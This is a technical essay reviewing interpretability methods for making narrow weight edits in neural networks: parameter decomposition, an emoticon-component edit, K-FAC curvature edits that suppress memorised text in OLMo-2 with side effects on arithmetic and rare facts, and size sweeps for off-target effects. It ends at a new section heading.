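There are far too many combinations to try them all, and random ones tend to miss the harmful cases. For example, suppose the second network marks 100 components as unimportant, but 50 of them each add 0.1 to an output and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing a random fraction of each component typically moves the output by about 0.3, while completely removing only the 50 that add moves it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use gradients to search for values of r that increase the KL divergence from the original outputs, and train the decomposition to withstand both these and random values.

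The same example shows why complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In a network where many unused circuits each add a little noise, a search can always add up only the noise of one sign. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want such a coincidence on one input to count against a decomposition. They therefore evaluate with a search that must use one set of r values for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find flaws affecting many inputs. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

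Two further penalties favour components that matter to few inputs. One grows with the total importance at each position. The other grows slightly faster than the number of positions at which a component matters, so splitting a component that does two unrelated jobs reduces it. For n positions with an importance of 1, this penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). If the constant of proportionality is 1, the penalty is 25.4 for one component that matters at eight positions, and 18.6 in total for two components that matter at four positions each. Only the requirement to withstand removals stops these penalties from producing spurious narrow components.

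Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the weight components are narrow because the method had more components available. They gave it between half and four times the number in their main run, and the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. For two transcoder methods, which decompose activations, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The number of available components is therefore unlikely to explain why the weight components are narrow.

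### How many components an input needs

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They left out the weights that convert tokens to and from activations and split the remaining 28 million into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use at the end. On average, 205 components had an importance above zero at any one position, so the average component in use mattered at 2.1% of positions.

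These 205 reproduce much but not all of the model's behaviour. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. Keeping only the components of non-zero importance gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. Removing random amounts of the unimportant components gave a loss of 2.84. The search for harmful combinations did much more damage when it ran longer.

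| Steps in the search for harmful removals | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67 nats, and the worst combinations of supposedly unimportant components give well over half that. Even the 20-step result is large compared with the earlier three-answer example, where the top answer changed at a divergence of 0.008. The figure of 205 therefore depends on which removals must leave the output nearly unchanged.

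For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of components that would preserve this prediction with everything else removed, and found that six were enough. Four carry the information that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, because some of the removed components favour other words. But when they searched for other components to leave in place that would harm the prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they required the set to withstand such harmful combinations, it grew to 150 components, and even then a harmful combination lowered the probability to 0.443.

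Six components can produce the word, but 150 help to determine its probability. The larger set matters more to someone choosing a weight change, because changing any of the 150 components could have an off-target effect on this prediction, even if the six-component explanation leaves that component out.

Removing components from the original model shows how much some of them matter individually. Removing one of the components that carry information about gender changes the model's top answer after "The princess lost" to "his". In a prompt containing "<u,v", the original model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one of two components lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then shifts towards other closing symbols, as if it still represented that a bracket was open but not which kind. These removals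 strongly affect the intended prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how they affect predictions on unrelated text.

### Rewriting the emoticon component

Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects in an editing experiment. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, for example by predicting "o" after a colon that begins an emoticon. The same characters appear in ordinary text, so making the model predict "o" after every colon would cause errors throughout. They found six components in one matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and chose one to edit.

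They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with one that raises the score for "o". If t is a direction of length 1 that represents "o" in the model's output stage, the new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αt)vᵀ,

where α sets the strength. The minus sign in front of αt is there because v·a is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives raise the score for "o".

At every token position, the edit changes the matrix's output by −(u + αt)(v·a). Where v·a is zero, the output doesn't change, though the edit can still affect those positions once the model passes information from other positions to them. A component can have zero causal importance at a token even when v·a is nonzero, because its output there has no effect on later stages. If the edit makes it write "o" instead, the new output may affect them. Removal tests only scale the component between full strength and zero,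 so they don't test an edit that gives it a new writing direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects by the average KL divergence from the original model. They calculated it over the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon in 50 held-out examples and, in a sample of the whole dataset, over all tokens where the component had no causal importance. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, rewarding "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalising changes to the surrounding tokens.

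| Edit being compared | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Larger than the manual edit's |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

The manual edit therefore had an advantage only when training examples were scarce and the test text was unlike them. Bushnaq and colleagues call the investigation very preliminary. They chose emoticons because a few components seemed to handle them almost exclusively, and they used the first readable editing technique they tried. They suggest that choosing a different writing direction to avoid disturbing the model's last layer might reduce the side effects.

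The component's causal importance determined which tokens counted as emoticons, both for scoring success and for excluding tokens from the dataset-wide measure. If the component also matters on some other kind of text, damage there would count as success or be excluded from the dataset-wide measure. Identifying emoticons without the decomposition would avoid this problem. Averages over the dataset could also hide a large effect on a few tokens.

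### Decomposing only the part that matters

Changing one behaviour may not require decomposing the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) proposes a version of decomposition that looks only for the components that process chosen inputs, which can be anything from a single prompt to a large task. One large component handles all other data, and the method does not split it up.

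They extracted a submodel for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, from a four-layer transformer. This took about 7% of the computation used for the published decomposition of the full model. In a 12-layer transformer, they removed memorised sequences and rewired others, and reported "negligible side effects on other inputs".

This fits the practical problem well, since we start with the relevant inputs and then search for a direction. But the method finds components by studying the target inputs, and a component that processes CSS may also help with other code. Whether its effect on other inputs counts as negligible then depends on how much related text the reference set contains. Splitting only part of a model also reveals less about which other behaviours depend on the same weights.

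### What gradients and removals can each show

A gradient test measures the effect of an infinitesimal step and a removal test measures the effect of a particular finite one, so each can miss effects that the other detects. Suppose a component contributes all of a score z = 10, and the network's output is the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.99995. This curve is almost flat near z = 10, so extrapolating from its slope suggests that removing the component would lower the probability by about 0.0005. Removing it lowers the probability to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that gradients can underestimate the effects of removals in language models for a similar reason, when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token.

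A removal test can also miss effects that other changes to the same component would have. In the two-unit model, removing the first unit lowers w₁ by exactly the onset size, so it has no effect at negative inputs, although a slightly larger change would. The test also doesn't cover moving the weight the other way or replacing part of the component, as the emoticon edit does.

Gradients are useful for a first search because they cover all directions at once. Removal requires a new run of the network for every combination removed, but it includes interactions that gradients can't capture. With either method, it is still necessary to run the network with the intended change at its intended size.

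### Objections

Some components matter to almost every input. In one attention layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, two components that help it look back at recent tokens had non-zero importance at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Narrow behaviours also depend on such components. For example, the information that the princess is female reaches the next word through an attention pathway that is nearly always active, so disabling that pathway to change the pronoun would affect almost all text. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether such "scaffolding" should count as a component at all, since their definition requires that few inputs use a component. The hypothesis therefore seems to describe some of a network's weights better than it describes all of them.

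Both approaches require a lot of computation. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed only one block of each real model to save memory and computing time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second network to predict causal importance. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the original model. By the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the original model. Targeted decomposition requires less computation, but Vigouroux and Sharkey still describe the optimisation problem as intricate, and models in everyday use are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the original model.

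The remaining objection is that the components leave part of the network's behaviour unexplained. An error of 40% in L3D means that the gradients contain other directions that the method hasn't found, some of which may be narrower or more useful. The error doesn't affect the slope along a known component, which anyone can calculate directly. For decompositions that rely on removal, the error affects what "unimportant" means. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed random amounts of unimportant components from random sets of matrices, the outputs still shifted by an average KL divergence of 0.24 nats. Removing a single component probably does less, because that shift came from many partial removals at once. But a causal importance of zero is a prediction that the effect will be small on this scale, so someone who needs a stricter tolerance has to measure the effect of each change separately.

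## Removing directions that are flat on average but sharp for a few inputs

Finding narrow directions by measuring curvature takes less compute than learning components, because researchers can estimate curvature from one sample of data and then sort the directions in a weight matrix from flat to steep. But as the two-unit model showed, a direction that is flat on average can still matter greatly for a few inputs.

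Suppose a reference set has 1,000 inputs, and the loss on each is at a minimum. Along direction A, the curvature is 100 for one input and 0 for the rest. Along direction B, it is 1 for every input, and along direction C it is 0.1 for every input. By the cr²/2 rule, a step of 0.5 has these effects:

| Direction | Average curvature | Rise in loss on each input | Rise in average loss | Effective number of inputs |
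|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 12.5 on one, 0 on the rest | 0.0125 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 on all | 0.125 | 1,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0125 on all | 0.0125 | 1,000 |

A step along A raises the average loss a tenth as much as a step along B, but does 100 times as much damage to one input. Averaging dilutes that damage. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from the company where Merullo and colleagues work, infers from this that a flat direction changes the loss on very few examples. Direction C is a counterexample, because it is as flat as A on average but affects every input weakly. Telling A from C requires the curvature for each input separately, which can then be used to calculate the effective number.

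Memorised examples may be the clearest real case of direction A. In Adam and colleagues' sampling experiment, random weight changes disturbed the loss on mislabelled images about twice as much as on other images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports related evidence for models that generate images. Two models trained on photographs of faces memorised about 23% and 40% of them, while the same designs trained on ImageNet memorised almost nothing. Curvature was higher for the faces. But this paper, like two earlier studies that Merullo and colleagues cite for the sharpness of memorised examples, measures curvature with respect to the input image, not the weights. All three therefore bear only indirectly on weight changes.

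### Locating memorised examples one at a time

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested several researchers' conclusion that networks memorise in their last few layers. They took image classifiers trained with 10% of the labels wrong, reset one layer to its starting weights, and retrained that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not used those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

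They then searched for individual units, one image at a time, using gradients to find the unit whose removal would most raise the loss on that image while keeping the loss low on a random batch of others. They switched that unit off and repeated the search until the prediction changed. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they had to switch off an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a clean one, and the units were spread over many layers. Removing the units for a mislabelled image also lowered accuracy on the other training images less than removing those for a clean image. Because the search penalised harm to other images, this shows that a fairly narrow change exists for each mislabelled image, but it doesn't show that the units have no other use.

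Maini and colleagues also trained networks to memorise images in known units. Some units were always on, and each image had a few more that were on only when the network trained on that image. Switching off the image-specific units after training cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7%. It also lowered accuracy on clean training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the clean images that the network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, so the units set aside for memorising wrong labels had also been helping it label unusual images correctly. *FairDropout* (2025) later applied the technique to spurious correlations, where a network relies on a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer.

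### Estimating curvature with K-FAC

Instead of searching for each example separately, Merullo and colleagues sort all the directions in a weight matrix by average curvature and remove the flattest. They measure curvature with the Fisher information,

F = average over inputs of Σ p(c) s(c) s(c)ᵀ,

where p(c) is the probability that the network gives to answer c, and s(c) is the gradient of log p(c) with respect to the weights. For a small weight change δ, the average KL divergence between the original and changed outputs is about δᵀFδ/2. The curvature along a direction therefore measures the average effect on the output, and calculating it requires no correct answers. It is never negative, so sharp directions for single inputs don't cancel in the average, but they are diluted.

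F is far too large to compute for a language model. A matrix with 4,000 incoming and 11,000 outgoing activations has 44 million weights, so its F would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC, takes advantage of the form of the gradient. If a is the vector of activations entering the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers leaving it, the gradient with respect to the weights is gaᵀ. K-FAC stores only two covariance matrices,

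C_in = average of aaᵀ and C_out = average of ggᵀ,

and approximates F by their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Here they have 16 million and 121 million entries. K-FAC is cheap enough that Porrello and colleagues, who use it as a penalty during fine-tuning, needed only four minutes to estimate the matrices for eight image tasks.

Merullo and colleagues collected these averages from about 20 million tokens of training text. To calculate g, they sampled each next token from the model's own predictions. Their edit then has four steps:

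1. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the average squared size of the activations or gradients along it.
2. Combine each gradient eigenvector uᵢ with each activation eigenvector vⱼ to form a rank-one component uᵢvⱼᵀ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Write the weight matrix W as a sum of these components, each multiplied by a coefficient cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
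4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, such as 60%, and set the other coefficients to zero.

For example, if the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for the gradients and 8 and 2 for the activations, the four components have curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. The first alone exceeds 60% of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

The ranking ignores how much of each component the matrix contains. Setting cᵢⱼ to zero moves the weights by the size of cᵢⱼ, so the predicted average KL divergence is λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ²/2. Removing a flat component with a large coefficient can therefore change the outputs more than removing a steeper one with a small coefficient. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project to reproduce the method on the one-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, plans to compare the original ranking with one that includes cᵢⱼ². The project's page lists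 expected results from the paper but no measurements of its own.

K-FAC also introduces a bias that affects narrow directions, because it replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. Suppose 999 of 1,000 inputs have activations along v₁ and gradients along u₁, and the remaining input has activations along v₂ and gradients along u₂, all of length 1.

| Component | True curvature | K-FAC estimate |
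|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁ᵀ | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| u₁v₂ᵀ | 0 | 0.001 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ | 0 | 0.001 |
| u₂v₂ᵀ | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

K-FAC ranks the component that affects one input below two components that affect none. This bias makes the edit more likely to remove narrow components, but it also makes the estimated curvature a poor measure of how many inputs a component affects.

### Suppressing recitation in OLMo-2

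Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues compared its activations on memorised and other text. At layer 22 of the seven-billion-weight model, activations along the flattest half of the eigenvectors were 23.1% stronger on memorised text, and those along the steepest tenth were 26% stronger on other text. Both kinds of text therefore activate both ends of the spectrum, in somewhat different proportions. This contrast is much weaker than the one between directions A and B.

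They then edited two weight matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. To measure recitation, they used training passages where the model, given 64 tokens, had reproduced the next 48 exactly, and historical quotations where it had reproduced the last eight tokens. They compared the edit with two alternatives. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, BalancedSubnet, which trains a mask that switches off individual weights to raise the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on ordinary text. The second, singular value decomposition (SVD), splits a matrix into rank-one parts and removes those that contribute least to the matrix, without using any text or gradients.

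| Method | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit greatly reduced recitation of quotations that the researchers had not used to choose its settings, while the trained mask mostly affected text similar to its training list. The rise in perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 equals an extra loss of 0.18 nats per token. On ordinary text, the mask better preserved the original ranking of the top ten tokens, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.91 for the other two methods, where 1 is a perfect match. But when given memorised prompts, the masked model often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over.

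SVD did nearly as well as K-FAC in this model, so it is hard to attribute the result to curvature. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the matrix's largest parts may happen to line up with the steepest directions, but they did not test this. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-weight model, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact and SVD left 39.6%, at similar perplexity.

Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt. If each token independently has a 93% chance of surviving an edit, only 3% of 48-token passages survive whole. For the eight-token quotations, a survival rate of 16% corresponds to about 80% per token. By this rough estimate, the edit disrupted the quotations more per token than the training text, even though a larger share of them survived whole. A fall in recitation therefore needs to be compared with the other damage an edit does to the model. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer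 Memories* (2026), a study of pruning attention heads, removing random heads from GPT-2-XL left fewer memorised sequences (330) than removing chosen heads (473), but it also severely damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues did not report a comparison with randomly chosen components.

The edited model could also still recite some memorised text. When the researchers varied the position of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring them back. Very common passages can survive the edit. Given the opening of the preamble to the US Constitution, the edited model still continued it word for word, as one would expect if the directions involved are not narrow.

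### Side effects on facts and arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on benchmarks that had nothing to do with recitation.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept | Example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4%, 81.2% |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0%, 72.0% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% | PopQA: 80.7%, 59.8% |
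| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K: 67.5%, 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9%, 3.4% |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep and wrote down the same addition as the original model, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score hardly changed.

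The ranges come from selected benchmarks, and some other results fall outside them. The edited model kept only 40% of its accuracy on a multistep arithmetic task and 88% on a task about following directions. The improvement on Boolean expressions could be partly due to chance. Scores on that task differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so the gain amounts to only 12 more correct answers.

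The trained mask had different side effects. The model kept 90% of its original accuracy on GSM8K and 97% on PopQA, but its score fell from 13.6% to 0.4% on sorting words and from 84.0% to 66.4% on judging statements about sports. Perplexity was similar after the two edits, so measuring it alone would not have shown which abilities each edit damaged.

The K-FAC edit seemed to reduce accuracy more for rare facts than for common ones. Accuracy for widely mentioned relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by a few points at most. For companies and their chief executives, it fell by 78% of its original value. Dilution would produce this pattern, because a direction needed for a rarely mentioned fact contributes little to the average curvature. But the evidence is indirect, because Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a property related to frequency, measured in an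 earlier model with different training data.

Removing weights doesn't always affect rare information most. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that rarely active features survived ordinary pruning of language models better than frequently active ones. Features in a model's activations aren't the same as facts, and the surviving features were no more important to the output than the fragile ones. Still, the contrast suggests that the loss of rare facts comes from choosing flat directions to remove, not from pruning itself.

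### Rare use is not the same as memorisation

Merullo and colleagues aimed the edit at memorised text, but the damage to arithmetic shows that the curvature ranking can't distinguish a passage learned word for word from a skill that few inputs need. A direction used for carrying digits may look flat on average because most text contains no sums, even if it works for sums the model has never seen.

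Goodfire's explanation is closer to memorisation, and compares the model's arithmetic to people's reliance on multiplication tables. In the paper, Merullo and colleagues are more cautious and accept that the flat directions "could correspond to precise and sophisticated structure". They found that arithmetic activated these directions more strongly than ordinary text did. Across the four tasks they plotted, activation roughly matched the damage from removing the directions. Measuring activation may therefore help predict side effects before an edit, but it doesn't show what the directions compute.

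Arithmetic may also suffer because it allows so little error. If each calculation is still correct 90% of the time, a problem that needs four of them keeps only 66% of its accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, since performance on simple sums with two-digit numbers fell sharply too. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models, where pruning neurons or weights to suppress memorisation greatly lowered accuracy on mathematical tasks. The paper's own method, which suppresses memorisation while the model is running, kept accuracy in those models close to the original.

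One test would be to collect the K-FAC statistics again on text with a lot of arithmetic. If the directions for arithmetic then became steep and the edit spared them, they would have been flat before because of the choice of reference set. A more direct way to separate calculation from memorised answers would be to train a model, apply the edit, and test it on sums whose answers can't be in its training data.

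The edit also relies on labels. Ranking directions by curvature requires no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used half of their memorised training passages to choose which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep, from 60% to 90%. Goodfire hopes that statistics of the data could eventually replace these examples. Until then, someone without such examples can't directly tell whether a layer's flat directions matter mainly to memorised text or to something else.

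### Image classifiers and exact curvature

Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet, with 10% of the labels wrong, and applied the edit to its first and last layers.

| Method | Wrong labels reproduced | Correct labels on mislabelled images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
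| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

Here curvature has a clear advantage over SVD, and the edit makes the classifier better at its task. The wrong labels didn't help it classify new images, so forgetting them did no harm. The same edit does more harm to a language model because the rare facts and arithmetic it disrupts are useful.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) come closest to an independent test in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They avoided K-FAC's bias by calculating the exact Fisher information for each layer of a ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, and another on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. They then kept only the steepest directions in a layer.

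In the first layer of the network trained with noise images, keeping about 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on CIFAR-10 but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, so no cut-off could separate them. The choice of layer also mattered in small transformers. Bernstein and colleagues trained these models to infer a linear rule from examples, and continued until the models began to memorise the training rules and got worse at new ones. Removing flat directions from one part of the second block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit elsewhere made the models worse.

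They also measured the effective number of inputs each direction matters to, as a share of the dataset. In the first layer of the network with noise images, this share fell about tenfold from the steepest directions to the flattest. Ordinary images contributed most to the steep directions, and noise images contributed most to the flat ones. This supports the idea that flat directions matter to fewer inputs, although the tenfold difference is much smaller than the thousandfold difference between directions A and B.

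The pattern disappeared, however, for mislabelled images, whose contribution relative to that of clean images was the same throughout the spectrum. Keeping only the steep directions still partly separated the two groups, and did so better when Bernstein and colleagues calculated the curvature from clean images alone. When they edited all the layers together, the separation failed if the sample included mislabelled images. Separating the groups well therefore required knowing which labels were wrong, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

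A linear model helps explain why useful directions disappear along with memorised ones. Bernstein and colleagues gave each training example r informative features and d random ones, which act as a barcode. The barcode carries no information about the right answer, but the model can use it to fit wrong labels. With n training examples, deleting the barcode weights lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

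variance of the label noise × d / (n − r − d − 1).

For n = 410, r = 10 and d = 100, this is about a third of the noise variance. But this figure assumes that someone can tell the two kinds of feature apart. In this model, curvature corresponds to a feature's variance, which is 1 for each barcode feature. An informative feature starts to blend with the barcode features when its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or 1.5 in this example. Removing the flat directions then removes part of the informative feature too. A language model could lose a rarely needed fact in the same way, though Bernstein and colleagues studied only small networks and caution against applying their results to larger ones.

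Measuring curvature on a single input avoids the ambiguity of the average. Bernstein and colleagues removed up to nine of the steepest directions for one image and checked the effect on other images. When they removed nine directions for one noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images stayed at 100%. The memorised noise images therefore share directions. Removing nine directions for one mislabelled image was much more selective. The network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled images their assigned labels, and test accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.4%. The targeted images switched to their true labels more often than they kept the false ones.

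## Making the change larger until other inputs are affected

Removing a direction, as in the edits for single images, tests only one size of change, so it doesn't show whether a slightly larger change would affect other inputs. A size sweep tests this by moving the weights different distances along one direction and measuring the effects on the whole reference set at each distance.

### How to run a size sweep

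1. Fix the direction v and rescale it to length 1. Choose the relevant inputs, the effect measure and the tolerance before looking at any results.
2. Choose sizes in both signs, each a constant multiple of the last, such as ±0.01, ±0.02 and ±0.04. The smallest should barely move the relevant outputs, and the largest should exceed the intended change.
3. For each size d, start again from the original weights W, change them to W + dv, and run the network on every input in the reference set.
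4. Plot the average effect on the relevant inputs against d. On the same graph, plot the largest effect on any other input.
5. For each sign, find the smallest size at which an off-target effect exceeds the tolerance. This is the onset size. A few more runs just below it will make the estimate more precise.

The size at which a change starts to affect other inputs can depend on whether the direction is added to the weights or subtracted from them. In the two-unit model, lowering w₁ affects the negative inputs once d passes 1, while raising it never affects them. The method used to find the direction may not determine which sign to use. Chrisman and colleagues note that L3D, which learns directions from gradients, is as likely to return a direction as its opposite.

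The onset size also depends on the reference set, because the most sensitive of the other inputs determines it. Adding inputs to the set can lower the onset size but never raise it. Reporting a steadier figure as well is therefore useful, such as the size at which 1% of the other inputs exceed the tolerance. Repeating the sweep along random directions provides a baseline.

Testing a range of sizes in both directions also separates the effect of slope from that of curvature. Suppose the loss on an input changes by a when the weight change is +d and by b when it is −d. Then (a − b)/2 is the part of the loss change that switches sign when the weight change does, and (a + b)/2 is the part that doesn't. If a = 0.05 and b = −0.03, the first part is 0.04 and the second is 0.01, so slope still matters more than curvature at this size.

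In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) applied this calculation to random weight changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The slope part dominated at noise of around 0.0001 per weight. At larger sizes, curvature dominated and the changes became harmful. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, they found no size at which the slope part clearly dominated. But Dufour and colleagues, using a larger model, found that first-order predictions still reproduced most token flips at ten times the 0.0001 noise level. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. A trained network's average loss has little slope, so curvature exceeds slope at smaller weight changes in the loss than in individual outputs.

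### A worked example

Suppose each relevant output moves by d, another output moves by 0.01d², and the tolerance is 0.01.

| Size d | Relevant effect | Off-target effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.09 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The off-target effect reaches the tolerance at d = 1, so the onset size is 1. As d grows from 1 to 3, the ratio of the relevant effect to the off-target effect falls from 100 to 33. Off-target effects can therefore appear while the change is still mostly narrow.

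Whether the weight change is still narrow enough at d = 3 also depends on how many other inputs it affects. With 10 relevant inputs and 990 others that behave like the one in the table, the 990 others account for 75% of the total change.

The onset size doesn't show how quickly the off-target effect grows beyond it. If the effect were 0.01d instead of 0.01d², the onset size would still be 1, but the ratio would stay at 100 for every d. The sweep distinguishes the two cases because doubling d doubles a linear effect and quadruples a quadratic one. The onset size is also more sensitive to the tolerance in the linear case, where raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.09 moves the onset size to 9, compared with 3 in the quadratic case.

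### Why predictions from the current weights fail

The off-target output in the table has a slope of zero at d = 0, so the first-order prediction is that it will never move. The error comes from the higher-order terms that this prediction leaves out. Including the next one gives

f(x, W + dv) ≈ f(x, W) + sd + cd²/2,

where s is the slope of the output along v and c is its curvature. Here s = 0 and c = 0.02, and solving cd²/2 = 0.01 gives the correct onset size of 1. Automatic differentiation software can compute c for one input and one direction without building the full Hessian, so this is an inexpensive check to run before a sweep.

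Extra terms don't help when a unit switches on or off. At x = −1 in the two-unit model, the output's slope, curvature and all higher derivatives are zero until d passes 1. It helps instead to calculate how close each unit is to switching. If a unit receives the value z and the weight change moves z at a rate r, the unit switches at d = −z/r. At x = −1, the first unit receives −1, and lowering w₁ raises this at a rate of 1, so the unit switches at d = 1. The formula is exact if only the weights in the unit's own layer change, because the activations entering that layer then stay the same. A switch may not affect the output, since later layers may not use the unit.

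The remaining source of error is interaction between directions. In the model f(x) = w₁w₂x with both weights at zero, changing either weight alone has no effect at any size, but changing both by 0.5 moves the output by 0.25x. The interaction is the effect of making both changes at once minus the sum of their separate effects. Even without interacting, effects can add up to exceed a tolerance. Two directions that each move an output by 0.006 are within a tolerance of 0.01 separately, but together they move it by 0.012.

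The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of directions swept together. With 20 sizes per direction, two directions take 400 runs and eight take about 26 billion. Testing all 28 pairs of eight directions takes 11,200 runs, but misses interactions that need three or more directions. Multiplying all the directions by one common factor and sweeping that factor takes only 20 runs, but covers a single line through the possible combinations.

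### Large steps along L3D directions

Chrisman and colleagues built their squaring model to test whether L3D's directions stay narrow over long distances. They considered their other toy models too easy a test because those models are linear apart from ReLUs, so they expected gradients to describe them perfectly until a ReLU switched on or off. But a model that is linear in its inputs may not be linear in its weights, as f(x) = w₁w₂x shows. In a two-layer model, a step that changes both layers at once produces a d² term even if no ReLU switches.

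The squaring model has four hidden layers of ten units. It takes five numbers between −1 and 1 and returns their squares. It uses GeLU units, a smooth variant of the ReLU, so off-target effects can grow gradually instead of starting at a sharp threshold. If the gradients stayed the same far from the current weights, a step of any length along one component would affect only the inputs that use it.

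That was roughly what happened. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant change remained high even when the steps were large enough to affect other inputs. But without figures for the ratio or for the step size at which other inputs were first affected, we can't tell whether the ratio stayed constant or fell as it does in the worked example.

Chrisman and colleagues tested two components at once, and the matching outputs moved mostly independently, which also suggests that interactions are weak. However, the test inputs may have been easy. Chrisman and colleagues report an input sparsity of 0.05. If this is the probability that each of the five numbers in an input is non-zero, about 77% of the inputs are all zeros and only 2% contain two or more non-zero numbers.

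In the superposition model, a long enough step along a component turned off the corresponding feature completely. Chrisman and colleagues say that turning off a computation is less straightforward when the loss landscape is more complex.

Researchers have two reasons to expect large models to behave well when their weights change by a large amount. First, related methods already work. Attribution patching uses gradients to predict the effect of replacing some of a model's activations. Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, can work even when scaled up beyond the activation differences they came from. Second, large models probably have more weights than they need, which may give them wider regions of low loss.

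Neither reason is directly about off-target effects. The first concerns activations, and mostly whether an intervention has its intended effect. The second concerns the average loss, which can stay low even when the model's outputs on a few inputs change a lot.

Chrisman and colleagues worry that some directions may curve so strongly that gradients describe them badly, and that a future training method might pack computations together so tightly that they interfere with each other much more. They hope that comparing each output with randomly chosen reference outputs will average out irregularities in the landscape. But the gradients are all computed at the same weights, so averaging them can't reveal a unit that would switch on after a larger change to the weights.

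### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

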